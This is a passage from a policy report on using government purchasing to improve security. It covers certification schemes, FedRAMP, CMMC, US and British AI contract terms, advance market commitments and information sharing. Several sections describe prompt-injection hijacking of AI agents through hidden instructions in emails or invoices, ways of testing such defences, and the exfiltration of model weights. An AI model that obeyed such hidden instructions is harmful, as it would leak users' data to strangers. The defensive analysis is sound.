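The NSA had more success with the STU-III, a telephone that encrypted calls. According to the National Academies, five companies competed to design it and three made it. They had a commercial product less than three years after the contract award, though this followed years of research. The price of a secure phone fell from more than $10,000 to about $2,000.

Cheaper electronics probably account for some of the fall in price. But the military also placed orders, and it understood that others might not buy a secure phone because it is useless unless the person at the other end has one. In 1990 the Pentagon therefore bought several thousand and set most of them aside to lend to its contractors. The phone's makers knew that the military wanted what they were building, whereas Digital Equipment had only the government's hope that customers would want a system like its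 own.

### The Common Criteria

The NSA's centre evaluated only American vendors' products, and other countries set up rival schemes. Vendors that sold in both the United States and Europe needed two evaluations. In the late 1990s, governments replaced these schemes with the Common Criteria, under which one country's evaluation counts in others.

From July 2002, US agencies had to choose evaluated products when they bought commercial security products for national security systems, such as those that hold classified information. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that agencies could ask to postpone compliance if no evaluated product met their needs or used current technology.

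The rule covered a fairly small market. *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006), a review of the office that ran the American scheme, found that agencies outside defence and national security could choose security products by their own criteria. An expert interviewed by Jackson for *The Common Criteria* (2007) said that even agencies under the rule could evade it fairly easily. The expert also saw little reason for a vendor to have its product evaluated before its competitors did, since it might gain nothing by doing so. If competitors' products had already been evaluated, the cheapest level might be enough to match them.

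Vendors chose one of ten approved laboratories and negotiated the price with it. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) call this a clear conflict of interest, and Anderson's experience of disputed evaluations supports this view. Under the Orange Book, the NSA's evaluators had no reason to please vendors, but also no reason to work quickly. A government could keep private laboratories and avoid much of the conflict by having vendors pay into a common fund and officials assign the laboratory.

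Vendors also wrote the claims that the laboratories tested. GAO reports that a product's place on the approved list meant only that it met those claims, not that it was secure. Suppose a vendor claims that its firewall, which filters network traffic, checks administrators' passwords and logs their changes. A laboratory could confirm both claims and still miss a flaw in the filter that lets an attacker take over the firewall.

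The testing did find real problems. Shostack, in *Common Criteria*, relays figures from Jean Schaffer, who ran the American scheme. Every product evaluated up to then had passed, but testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30 per cent of them and added or extended security features in about 40 per cent. Vendors could fix a product during its evaluation, so the perfect pass rate doesn't prove that the laboratories were lenient. However, Larsen and colleagues found that evaluations often changed either the product or the vendor's claims about it, and a vendor that passes by claiming less hasn't made its product safer. The certificate also can't help a buyer choose between two certified products, since every finished evaluation earns one.

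Delay remained a problem. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reports that agencies often found the list lacked the products they needed or had only older versions. An agency might then have had to choose between a certified version and a newer one with fewer known flaws. Schneider, in slides on the same review that Larsen led, said that evaluations cost too much for products that needed only low assurance.

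A product was supposed to need only one security evaluation for all buyers, but this didn't happen even within the Pentagon. In Nextgov's *DOD must fix product security evaluation process, officials say* (2008), a senior defence official complained that the armed services too often analysed products again after certification. Vendors have less reason to pay for the first evaluation if they expect several more.

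GAO found that nobody had measured whether the scheme worked. Larsen and colleagues could not gather enough evidence on its costs and benefits to make a business case for it, but they recommended keeping it and restoring its original scope because they found no proven alternative. According to Lipner, researchers who began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s showed that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. In 2014 the people running the American scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and limited it to narrow tests of particular features.

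### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, lets federal agencies share security assessments of cloud services. An independent assessor examines a service, a federal agency reviews the results and authorises the service, and other agencies can then reuse most of that work.

This part of the programme has worked fairly well. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) counted 300 authorised services in April 2023 and 1,478 uses of them by the 24 largest agencies, or about five agencies per service. Most agencies that tracked the cost of sponsoring a service put it between $69,000 and $400,000. If each reuse saved $69,000, the total saving would be about $80 million, though agencies still have to do some checking when they reuse an authorisation.

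Approval is expensive for cloud companies. Eight gave GAO estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaging $1.55 million, and four of them left out the cost of their own staff and contractors. A company with $100 million in annual federal sales could easily afford that average, but it would exceed a full year of federal sales for a company with $1 million.

Small companies also had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies said they wanted the service but did not want to pay to authorise it. This is the free riding that Varian described, with agencies in place of companies. A central fund that paid the first agency's costs could solve this for much less money than subsidising the cloud companies.

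Critics in FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds* say the FedRAMP process is slow and costly and creates a barrier to entry. High fixed costs favour large providers, but size is an advantage in this market anyway, so it's hard to say how much FedRAMP has added to its concentration. The FSCAC, a committee that advises the government on secure cloud services, suggests in a draft memo that small providers could inherit security controls from big ones. This would make approval cheaper for them, but it could also strengthen the largest companies, because small providers would depend on a larger company that might also be a competitor.

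Private customers may gain little from the programme. Four of the companies told GAO that they had to run separate versions of functions such as vulnerability management for commercial and federal customers. Improvements to the federal versions don't automatically reach commercial customers.

Nine of the major agencies still reported using unauthorised cloud services in late 2022. One was the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP.

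The government has since tried to speed up approvals, but the effort started badly. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that officials had closed one route to authorisation before they had a replacement, which created a bottleneck and left companies that had already invested in the process unsure how to proceed. A redesign called FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks and lets companies apply without a sponsor, which should reduce the delay and the free riding. Automated checks can confirm that a company encrypts its stored data, but they are less likely to detect that an employee would give a password to a convincing caller. GAO's report, which came before the redesign, covered use, costs and delays, so it doesn't show whether authorised services suffer fewer break-ins.

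### The Pentagon's contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a US defence programme that certifies companies instead of products. It aims to protect sensitive military information on contractors' computers.

Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold such information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. At first the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own reports of whether they complied. According to the US Justice Department, one contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 out of 110, and an outside consultant later put the score at minus 142, on a scale that deducts points for each missing protection. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. One settlement can't show how common such errors were, but the Pentagon's inspector general had found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently use basic protections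 such as strong passwords.

Self-attestation puts honest contractors at a disadvantage, because admitting to gaps may lose them the contract immediately, while overstating a score has consequences only if somebody checks. The Pentagon therefore plans to require outside assessments for most companies that hold the more sensitive information.

The official estimate of the cost to companies is about $4 billion a year. A small company would pay about $105,000 every three years for an outside assessment and the related paperwork. The estimate excludes the cost of the protections themselves, on the grounds that earlier contracts already required them. A small supplier that earns 8 per cent on defence sales of $500,000 a year makes a profit of $120,000 over three years, and the assessment and paperwork would take 87 per cent of it. Some suppliers will probably leave the defence market rather than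 pay.

CMMC requirements began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly with self-assessment. The Pentagon plans to start outside assessments on a large scale a year later and to have the full programme in place by November 2028. Officials expect about 77,000 companies to need an outside assessment every three years, or nearly 26,000 a year. If there were 100 assessment firms, each would have to complete about five a week. The contractor chooses and pays the assessor, as vendors did under the Common Criteria, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient, though a shortage of assessors might weaken that incentive.

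A contractor can also keep military information on a separate network and have only that network assessed. This protects the Pentagon's information cheaply, but it doesn't improve security for the contractor's other customers.

The gradual start would let the Pentagon compare break-ins at similar companies whose contracts came up for renewal shortly before and shortly after the requirement took effect, an opportunity missed in earlier schemes. As with grants, the Pentagon would need to test both groups itself instead of relying on reported attacks.

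### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is much less demanding. Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a certificate for some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal information or certain computer services. The scheme's five requirements are firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who can use which accounts, and protection against malicious software.

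For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a company fills in a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. A small company pays a few hundred pounds. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests of the company's computers. Any organisation can apply, and some private companies require certificates from their own suppliers, so the scheme's effect extends beyond government contracts. Uptake is still low; in the government's 2025 survey, about 3 per cent of businesses said they followed the scheme.

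An official impact evaluation in 2024 found that about four in five certified organisations were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. But these organisations had chosen or been obliged to pay for a certificate, and few could have known how many attacks the controls had stopped.

The government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. If 50 in every 1,000 other companies claimed in a year, only four in every 1,000 certified ones would. But the scheme may not have caused the whole difference, because companies that seek a certificate probably already take more care than most. If 20 in every 1,000 certified companies would have claimed without the scheme, it reduced their claims by 80 per cent, but if only five would have, it reduced them by 20 per cent.

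Some of the difference may also come from the insurance, because many small companies receive a basic policy with their certificate and won't claim on it if they forget they have it. Selection could also work in the other direction, because a company that needs a certificate for a government contract may hold more valuable data and attract more attacks.

A fairer test would be to offer free certification to a random half of a large group of small companies and compare break-ins in the two halves. Until someone does this, the best argument for Cyber Essentials is that its requirements are cheap to meet and address common methods of attack. Prompt updates, for instance, stop an attacker from using flaws that the vendor has already fixed.

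### What makes a purchasing rule work

| Rule | What evaluators check | Main obstacle | Usual way around it | Evidence on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Security features and design | Too few evaluators | Buying unrated products | Little direct evidence |
| Common Criteria | The vendor's own claims | Slow, costly evaluations | Postponed compliance | Evaluated products did no better |
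| FedRAMP | A cloud service's security controls | High cost, lack of sponsors | Using unauthorised services | GAO did not examine this |
| CMMC | A contractor's security controls | Cost to small suppliers | Overstated scores, before outside assessment | Too early |
| Cyber Essentials | Five basic protections | Low uptake outside contracts | Remaining uncertified | Fewer insurance claims, but no fair comparison |

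Delays and waivers do more damage than they seem to, because both reduce what a vendor gains by complying. Take the software company that would spend $6 million to protect government sales worth $10 million. Let *d* be the years that evaluation takes out of the product's five-year life, and *w* the share of purchases for which agencies waive the rule. The company's gain from complying, in millions of dollars, is

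2(5 − *d*)(1 − *w*) − 6

With no delay and no waivers, the gain is $4 million. It disappears if evaluation takes two years, or if agencies waive the rule for 40 per cent of their purchases. If evaluation takes one year, waivers for 25 per cent of purchases are enough to remove it.

Delays also cause waivers, because an agency that needs a database this year can't wait two years for a certified one. Vendors see that uncertified products still sell, so fewer apply for evaluation. Agencies then have fewer certified products available and need more waivers. A government that wants to be strict about waivers therefore has to pay for enough evaluators first.

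Doubts about the government's commitment have the same effect as waivers. If the company sees only an even chance that agencies will enforce the rule, its expected benefit is $5 million and it won't spend the $6 million. Firm orders, like those for the STU-III, are more convincing than a policy with a deadline five years away. The "C2 by '92" rule succeeded with a weaker promise because most vendors could meet it cheaply with the products they already sold.

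A requirement also has to be specific enough for a vendor to know beforehand whether its product will pass, which IBM didn't know about RACF. But the features that are easiest to test aren't always the ones that stop attackers. An evaluator can quickly confirm that a product keeps a log, but may need weeks of skilled work to find the flaw that lets an intruder in. An agency could use a short list of testable requirements to decide which products it may buy, then hire testers to attack a sample of the approved products every year. If most of them failed, the agency would know it needed a better list.

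## Can government purchasing create a market for AI security?

Governments have begun to include AI security terms in their contracts, though the terms in force mostly cover protecting government data. The US Congress has ordered stricter rules for military suppliers but set no date for them, and Britain is paying companies to develop protection for AI agents without promising to buy it. A firmer promise to buy would require a test of how well a product resists attack, and that test is the hardest part to provide.

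### What US law requires

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires, and to make the contractors that develop, deploy, store or host those systems follow it. The framework must address poisoned training data, tampering, disloyal employees and theft, and it covers model weights as well as finished products. At the strictest level, contractors would have to protect AI systems about as well as the government protects its national security systems.

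Officials will have to decide whether the rules cover every copy of a model or only the one the military uses. If a developer keeps the military's copy in a guarded building and runs the same model for other customers in an ordinary data centre, a thief will target the copy in the data centre.

The act sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It asked only for a progress report by 16 June 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). It also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suspect that speed will take priority. They cite a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

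Another provision, Section 1533, sets up a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues note that the team's method isn't due until June 2027, and its assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a very capable model with 50 specialist users might not be assessed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two more provisions. The table lists them along with a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the US government.

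| US measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Requires a Pentagon policy on AI security, including jailbreaks and poisoned data | Binds the Pentagon |
| Section 1513 | Requires security rules for AI contractors | Binds the Pentagon to write them, with no deadline |
| Section 1532 | Bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | A prohibition, with waivers case by case |
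| Section 1533 | Requires a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models | Due June 2027 |
| GSA clause | Sets terms for language models that handle government data | In new GSA contracts since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking still to come |

Congress has not yet finished negotiating the fiscal 2027 act, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but also a framework for deploying models quickly.

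### Terms for civilian agencies

In memo M-25-22, the White House budget office had already told agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) explains that GSA wrote its clause to carry out that guidance. The first draft, in March 2026, would have banned AI components from foreign companies. GSA dropped the ban after industry objected and narrowed the clause further before issuing it on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause departs from GSA's own regulations and that GSA can rescind it or replace it with a formal rule.

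Contractors must keep government data separate from other customers' data and generally store it in agreed locations or FedRAMP-authorised cloud services. They have 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect the data. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that an AI agent must provide a record of the steps it takes. If a change to a model materially weakens its safeguards, the contractor must tell the government within seven days.

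Suppose a hidden instruction in an email causes a tax agency's AI agent to send someone's file to a stranger. The contractor would have to report it, and investigators could trace what the agent did. But these duties don't limit how often such attacks may succeed. If attackers can hijack one product in 2 per cent of attempts and another in 20 per cent, both vendors can comply. The vendor of the more secure product gains from the clause only if agencies run their own tests, which the clause allows, and choose products by the results.

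The clause also leaves out AI that a contractor uses only for its internal work, even if some government data passes through it. An accounting firm's internal AI assistant could therefore expose an agency's documents without the clause applying. GSA had a reason for this limit, since extending the clause to every such tool would have imposed costs on thousands of companies that don't sell AI.

### Britain pays for demonstrators

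Britain launched its Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme on 31 August 2026, with up to £100 million to spend over its lifetime. One of its first four competitions is on the security and resilience of AI agents, and the National Cyber Security Centre is a partner. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* says the scheme is meant to help products that are past early research but still need to prove themselves with a real customer.

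The scheme is open to small companies and start-ups registered in the UK. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and most will probably be worth £1–3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). The government sets no minimum turnover or cash reserve, and it may pay in advance if a company would otherwise run short of money. Companies keep the intellectual property they create.

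If the agent competition received a quarter of the £100 million and the average contract was worth £2 million, it could support about 12 projects. The number may be lower because the government plans to add more competitions. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* was still inviting applications after the launch and listed no winners.

Applicants in the agent competition can propose a way for an organisation's security chief to judge the risk of a specific agent in a specific setting, a way to reduce that risk, or both. A project that only measures risk could be the better use of £2 million, even though it won't make any agent safer by itself, because neither the government nor private buyers can reward safer agents until they can recognise them.

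Because this is pre-commercial procurement, a company whose demonstrator works still has to persuade a department to buy the finished product. The Air Force's open competitions led to military contracts for some winners, but the Air Force had a large budget for buying what it liked. British departments could strengthen the incentive by setting aside money now to buy the best products. The competition favours solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software. This should spread the benefit but may leave the winner with less to sell.

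### The vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, Britain, Italy, Canada, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to help supply the vaccines to poor countries. A manufacturer could claim a share if its vaccine met a published specification and it agreed to sell doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each.

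A manufacturer's share of the subsidy depended on how much it offered to supply, compared with a target of 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that offered 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the target, could receive $225 million. The donors paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose until the money ran out, so the manufacturer earned $7 a dose on about the first 64 million doses and at most $3.50 on the rest. The higher early price helped pay for factories, and the $3.50 cap kept the vaccine affordable after the subsidy ended.

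*Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, reports that three vaccines qualified in the first decade and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Not all of this was due to the commitment, because Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, would probably have bought some pneumococcal vaccine anyway. The paper compares the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment and reached children in poor countries more slowly. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines also differed in other ways, and Kremer had helped to develop the idea of advance commitments.

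The first two manufacturers, GSK and Pfizer, already had vaccines in late development for rich countries, so the money probably did more to expand supply than to encourage invention. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that the scheme overpaid two large companies. Some AI security products are at the same stage, such as filters and monitoring tools that a bank can afford but a rural hospital can't. A commitment to buy these for hospitals would resemble the vaccine case more than a commitment to buy a complete fix for prompt injection, which nobody has invented.

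### What a commitment for AI agents would need

Suppose a government wants protection for AI agents that read email from strangers. It promises a subsidy of $100 per agent-year (one agent protected for one year), up to 2 million agent-years, or $200 million in total. In return, the developer agrees to charge no more than $40 per agent-year during the subsidy and afterwards. Supplying the protection costs the developer $20 per agent-year, so at the $40 price it earns $120 on each subsidised agent-year and $20 on each one after that.

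If the product would cost $60 million to develop, the developer needs to sell 3 million agent-years to recover that without the subsidy, but only 500,000 with it. If it has a one in four chance of developing a product that works, and that product would win all the subsidised sales, it can expect a quarter of $240 million, or $60 million, which just covers the cost. If it also thinks there is a one in five chance that the government will back out, the expected return drops to $48 million and it won't start.

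The vaccine donors dealt with that last risk by signing binding agreements, and the World Bank promised to pay even if a donor didn't. A government could put its $200 million in a separate account that later ministers or legislators couldn't spend on anything else. The GSA clause, by contrast, lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. That may be wise for an agency that discovers a dangerous flaw, but a developer can't borrow $60 million against such a contract.

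The government also has to allow for competitors when it sets the price. If two developers expect to split the subsidised sales, each will count on only $30 million back on the $60 million it spends, and neither will begin. The government could double the fund or accept that only one company will try. It doesn't know the development cost, so it may set the subsidy too low to attract anyone, or so high that a company makes a large profit on a product it had nearly finished.

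### A test that attackers don't follow

The specification for the pneumococcal vaccine listed strains the product had to cover, and regulators could use a blood test to judge whether it was likely to protect a child. There is no equivalent test for an AI agent. The bacteria also change over years as vaccination spreads, whereas an attacker can start looking for a way around a new defence the same day they read about it.

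A fixed test would soon stop measuring how well a product resists new attacks. If the government requires a product to stop 99 per cent of 500 published attacks, a developer can train a filter on those attacks until it stops 495 of them, yet an attacker who rewrites them may still succeed 30 per cent of the time. Keeping the attacks secret helps for a while, but a developer that can submit its product repeatedly will learn from each result what the testers are looking for.

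Larger tests don't solve this. If testers try 300 attacks and all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of similar attacks would succeed, but an attacker has no reason to choose similar ones. Even a true success rate of 1 per cent would be poor protection for an agent that receives 1,000 malicious messages a month, because about ten would get through.

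The government could instead keep attacking the product after buying it. Independent testers might have a month each quarter to hijack the agent by any method, with a bonus for each success, and the developer's subsidy would depend on the result. If each trial cost $250,000, testing five products for five years would cost $25 million, an eighth of the $200 million fund. The developer couldn't prepare for a fixed list of attacks, but it also couldn't predict whether it would be paid, since a new kind of attack might defeat all five products in the same month. To reduce that risk, the government could pay part of the subsidy if the developer fixed the flaw quickly, say within two weeks.

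A public bounty would measure in dollars how hard it is to hijack a protected agent. The government could offer $100,000 to anyone who succeeds, and raise the sum until somebody does. If nobody claims it, a working attack is probably expensive to find, unless someone has found one and is saving it for a more valuable target. The developer might also pay a successful attacker more than $100,000 to keep quiet, so the bounty should be large relative to the subsidy at stake.

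Payment by results avoids artificial tests. A hospital could hold back half the price for a year and pay it only if nobody hijacks its AI agent. But a hospital that nobody tried to attack would pay as much as one whose product stopped a hundred attempts. Some hijackings also go unnoticed, and the vendor, which often runs the monitoring software, would lose money by finding one. Start-ups would have to wait for money they need to pay staff, a problem Britain's upfront payments are meant to solve.

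A specification that assumes the attacker will sometimes fool the model may be easier to write. A contract could require ordinary software, separate from the model, to prevent an agent that reads outside email from sending a file to a new address until a person approves the transfer. Engineers can inspect that software and test it in the usual way. A clever message might still persuade the person to approve the transfer, and an agent that asks for approval too often isn't much use. But the limit would hold even against prompts that nobody has thought of yet, which no filter is guaranteed to block.

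Inspectors can also check some protections for model weights. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the computers holding them can send out only 1 megabyte a second, copying the weights would take at least 23 days. An inspector can measure that speed, though a thief might compress the file, carry out a disk or find a connection the inspector missed. A government would do better to offer firm orders for measures like this and leave general resistance to prompt injection to research and demonstration projects until someone has a test worth paying for.

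### How much the government buys

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts to four leading AI developers, each worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees' Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The largest developers now sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in one year, it would make up only 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a company with annual sales of $50 billion.

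If the company kept 40 per cent of that as profit, it would be willing to spend up to $80 million on security to keep the contract. That would pay for audit records, outside testing and a better monitoring system, but perhaps not for rebuilding the data centres that serve all its customers. Anthropic spent more than 100 times as much on research and development in the first half of 2026. Strict rules backed only by Pentagon contracts could therefore lead a developer to build a small secure service for the military and leave its main products unchanged, as some cloud companies did under FedRAMP.

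Other buyers add to this influence. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in 2025 that GSA had put the three companies' products on a list from which federal, state and local governments can buy. If large banks also copied the government's terms, many more of a developer's sales would depend on meeting them. But banks would copy only terms they found useful, and a rule on where to store federal data wouldn't help them choose a safer agent.

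Government contracts influence small suppliers more than large ones. A start-up with sales of £3 million a year would change its plans to win a £2 million contract, but a frontier AI company might not. A government commitment to buy products that protect AI models is therefore likely to have more effect per pound than security conditions on purchases of the models themselves, as long as start-ups can protect models they don't control.

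Data centres could give the US government more influence than software does. The administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 6 per cent of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. An owner spending that much could ask equipment makers to protect model weights better, and the makers could then offer the same equipment to private customers. This was only a budget request, and House appropriators had called the funding plan behind it "risky and uncoordinated".

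### A buyer that wants fewer restrictions

A government can also use its purchasing power to press a developer to remove restrictions on a model. Anthropic was one of the four companies with a Pentagon contract. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes how the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Negotiations failed. In February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps its products out of Pentagon work. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies also received orders to stop using its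 technology.

The Pentagon argues that a military can't rely on a supplier that builds its own limits into a product and might change it again. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the contract allowed. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law applied to what the company did, regardless of its reasons.

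Anthropic says the government misused a national security law to retaliate against it for its views. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had ruled for the company on a parallel designation under a different law. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic is considering a further challenge. The appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government.

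The disputed restrictions limit what a customer may do with Claude, so lifting them wouldn't necessarily make the model easier for an outsider to hijack. But a model update can affect both security and what the customer can do. Anthropic could use an update to fix a weakness that attackers had found, and the Pentagon feared that the company could use one to make the model refuse an order. A contract could let the supplier send urgent security fixes while giving the customer time to test any other change before installing it.

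The dispute may also make companies more reluctant to invest in security for government customers. A developer could spend $60 million to meet a specification and then lose the sales over an unrelated disagreement. GSA removed one likely source of such disagreements in June, when it pulled back from a draft term that would have let the government use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An advance commitment could go further by guaranteeing compensation to any developer the government drops whose product still passes the test.

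## Do information-sharing partnerships and shared services work?

A government can also try to improve security by helping organisations warn each other about attacks. This should be one of its cheapest tools, because a warning costs almost nothing to copy. But companies would often rather receive warnings than send them, and the organisations that most need help may have nobody to act on them. Shared services, in which one body does security work for many organisations, suit those organisations better but need steady funding.

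### Why companies keep attacks to themselves

Suppose an attacker hijacks a bank's AI agent with instructions hidden in an invoice. The bank could warn other banks within the hour so that they could block similar invoices. But if the warning suggests that the bank was careless, customers might sue, a regulator might use it as evidence, and a newspaper might publish it. Say lawyers' fees and these risks cost the bank $50,000, and the warning saves 20 other banks $10,000 each. The banks as a group gain $150,000, but the bank that sends the warning loses $50,000.

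Companies can also use others' warnings without sharing their own. In 2003, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn, extended their work on security spending to information sharing. They found that companies that share information may spend less on security and still be better protected, so a fall in members' security budgets wouldn't show that a sharing scheme had failed. But each company has a reason to break the agreement and free ride.

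Sharing bodies try to make reporting less risky for their members. Many let members report anonymously through the body's staff, or mark a report to limit who may see it. Small groups also encourage reporting, because ten banks that talk every week will notice which one never contributes. But small groups tend to leave out organisations that none of their members know.

### Sharing centres and the 2015 Act

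In 1998, a directive from President Clinton encouraged major American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The banks opened theirs in 1999, and electricity, health care and other industries followed. Members' fees pay for much of the centres' work. Banks keep paying, which suggests they find the centres' warnings useful, though it doesn't show how many attacks the warnings have prevented.

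The centre for state and local governments relied on federal money to offer free warnings and monitoring to places that couldn't pay. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut part of that money in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the centre that September. The nonprofit that runs the centre then began charging for membership. A large county can probably afford the fee, but a small town with one part-time computer technician may drop out.

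Congress tried to remove the legal obstacles with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the act protects companies from liability, gives antitrust protection to those that work together on security, keeps shared information confidential, and offers some protection from regulators.

Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security opened a free automated feed of threat data. Nextgov reported in 2018 that about 190 organisations outside the federal government had signed up, but only six were sharing data through it. The department's inspector general found in 2020 that the data often lacked the context recipients needed. For instance, a hospital can do little with an internet address on a list of threats if it doesn't know what the attacker did from that address. In 2024, the inspector general reported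 that the amount of data shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

This is a poor record for the feed, but the act also protects companies that share through an ISAC or directly with each other. Companies may prefer sharing with people they know to sending information to a government database. AI may make the data more useful. The National Academies expect AI to help combine threat information automatically and share it on a larger scale, though they think this will require new incentives.

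The act has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The first lapse lasted about six weeks, during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. The sharing centres could estimate how much the legal protection matters to companies by comparing the number of reports they received in those weeks with the numbers from the weeks before and after.

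The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). A defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would renew the act until 2035 and add a definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Thirty-five business associations support this, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. Another obstacle is that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

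Information that companies share before the act expires stays protected, so the uncertainty mainly discourages new commitments. A company's lawyers might approve a single report today but hesitate over a $500,000 system that would share data automatically for the next five years.

### Working together during an attack

In August 2021, CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative so that government agencies, cloud providers and security companies could plan their responses to attacks together. That December, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, open-source software that vendors had built into a huge number of products. Members of the collaborative shared what they knew, and CISA published a list of affected products. Many of the member companies would have talked to each other anyway, so it's hard to say how much time the collaborative saved.

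In January 2025, the collaborative published a guide to reporting security incidents that involve AI systems, one of the few government sharing efforts to deal directly with AI security. But such partnerships depend on people who know and trust each other, and can lose much of their value when those people leave. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has since hollowed out CISA, ended an important way for it to work with industry, and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. By October 2026, CISA had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

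### A catalogue that depended on one contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Without these numbers, two security companies might give the same flaw different names, and a hospital that had fixed it under one name might waste a day looking for it under the other. Anyone can use the catalogue for free, so each of the thousands of companies that benefit from it would prefer someone else to pay for it.

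The US government has for years funded the CVE programme, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, through a CISA contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment and the catalogue kept running, but many security teams learned for the first time that a tool they used every day had a single funder.

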